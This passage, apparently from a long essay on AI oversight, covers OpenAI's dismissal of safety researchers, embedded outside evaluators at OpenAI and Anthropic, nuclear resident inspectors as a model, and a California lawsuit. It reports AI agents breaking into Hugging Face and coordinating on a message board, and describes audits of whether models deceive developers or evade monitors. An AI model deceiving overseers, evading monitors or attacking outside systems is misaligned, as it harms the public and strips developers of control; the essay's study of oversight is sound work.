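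Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI attributed his firing to the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

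OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the letter that models need to be kept open to monitoring. They also said they generally keep employment matters private.

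Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements which account is right. The company may have sound reasons to withhold the details of a leak, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Even if the dismissals were justified, they will probably make some employees more cautious, because colleagues know that people who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs but don't know which conversations broke the rules.

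Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him he was no longer trusted. The researchers addressed their letter to the board, its safety committee and two advisory groups. A complaint about the people who run safety has to go to someone who doesn't work for them, and Schuett's internal auditors would be well placed to receive it. They could examine the evidence in private and tell the board whether the stated reasons were sound. OpenAI could also give its staff a written list of what they may share with assessors, and name someone to decide doubtful cases within a day.

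### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The terms in the table below come mainly from that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Assessor | Main task | Access and length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
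| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run; a broader review of monitoring if both sides agree on its scope | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and staff, with about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Finding and correcting problems during training by studying models' internal activity | Researchers placed inside the company, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

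Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI if they all work full time, about 16 times as much as the two researchers spent in the summer pilot. Apollo also has better publication terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

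The rules on interviews are tighter. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These rules protect employees from careless quotation and the company from rumours, but they also let OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if the only evidence is what an employee said.

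Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* explains that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee worried about the central safety function might reasonably decide not to contact Apollo. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

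OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing its safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access and that it was only a starting point. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa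 por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side had publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since even the largest run is only one part of one model's training. The run could show whether training rewarded deception, the first of four claims that Apollo agreed to assess. The others are about whether hard tests can provoke deception, whether models attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect it. Apollo can't settle those from a single run. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing, but far better than a confident verdict based on too little evidence.

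The assessments' scopes also leave out much of what a central safety function does. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they largely exclude copies of its models in partners' clouds. For the invented developer, similar agreements might cover parts of the four unusual sites and none of the 21 partner regions.

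### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic has chosen Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic intends to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. As described, this access is broader than any of the four OpenAI scopes.

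Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic are a larger concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A harsh report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee, and its staff will know that without being told. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported much more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

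Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR has already evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. An evaluator with outside funding doesn't need a fee from the developer, but it still depends on the developer for access and may not be invited back if it causes offense.

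Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year, which is nearly twice INPO's annual budget. Much of the money will presumably go to other safety work, but the comparison suggests that developers could afford a common fund. An independent body could use it to pay evaluators and assign them to each developer. It could also negotiate once with each cloud provider for access to partner regions, so that evaluators don't have to ask separately.

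### Inspectors who stay

The government can send inspectors whether or not a company wants them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors at American nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and its long-standing policy is to keep at least two at each operating site. With more than 50 sites, that requires over 100 inspectors. Federal rules require each plant to give its resident inspectors office space and immediate access. Operators pay for inspections through fees to the NRC and don't choose their own inspectors.

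A resident inspector normally stays at one site for no more than seven years, which limits the home blindness that Selting describes but leaves enough time to learn which repairs keep failing. The inspector still checks only samples of the plant's work, because the licence holder has primary responsibility for safety, according to NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

The NRC's new chief inspector may help the agency spot the same weakness at several plants run by one company, which no resident inspector can do alone. The agency's recent cut in routine inspection hours will make it harder for inspectors to notice problems they weren't already looking for. Resident inspectors can miss serious faults even without such a cut. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor lid, but the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, found the hole.

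Governments check AI developers mostly by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute. The leading developers also committed to independent outside assessments in an accord signed at the White House in 2026. These arrangements give governments information, but developers can stop answering questions they dislike.

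The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, and it would also let the government block dangerous models. In early December 2026 it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

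Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, these evaluators would work inside the company but answer to the government. A nuclear inspector has only one plant to learn, though, while an AI developer can move its riskiest work to another cluster overnight. If the evaluators all sat at headquarters, they would see mainly what the central safety function showed them. Placing two at each of the hypothetical developer's 25 sites would require 50 evaluators, most of them watching nearly identical partner regions. Placing two at each of the four unusual sites and assigning two more to cover all the partner regions would require ten, which seems a much better use of scarce experts.

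The pair responsible for partner regions would need access to the cloud companies' logs. A law that covered only the company that trained a model would not give them that access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so the government might already have evaluators inside those companies, but Congress would have to make clear that those evaluators could also inspect other developers' models there.

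Posting limits would also need adjusting. After seven years, an evaluator would have seen many generations of models and might hope for a much better-paid job at the developer. Limiting postings to two or three years, and barring evaluators from working for that company for a period afterward, would reduce the risk. These restrictions would also discourage some good applicants, so the government would have to pay well.

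### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its four assessors. The suit alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

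A lawsuit can give California's lawyers evidence that the embedded assessors can't get. The lawyers can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal messages, including the Slack conversations that none of the assessors may read, and can seek records from its cloud partners. They can also question employees who are not on any approved list. But OpenAI can contest each demand, and the process may take years.

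A large penalty could persuade other developers to give their central safety functions more staff and authority, since boards understand legal costs. But California did not file its suit until 128 days after agents first broke into Hugging Face. A resident inspector with access to OpenAI's research clusters in late May could have asked about the agents' message board more than six weeks before the break-in.
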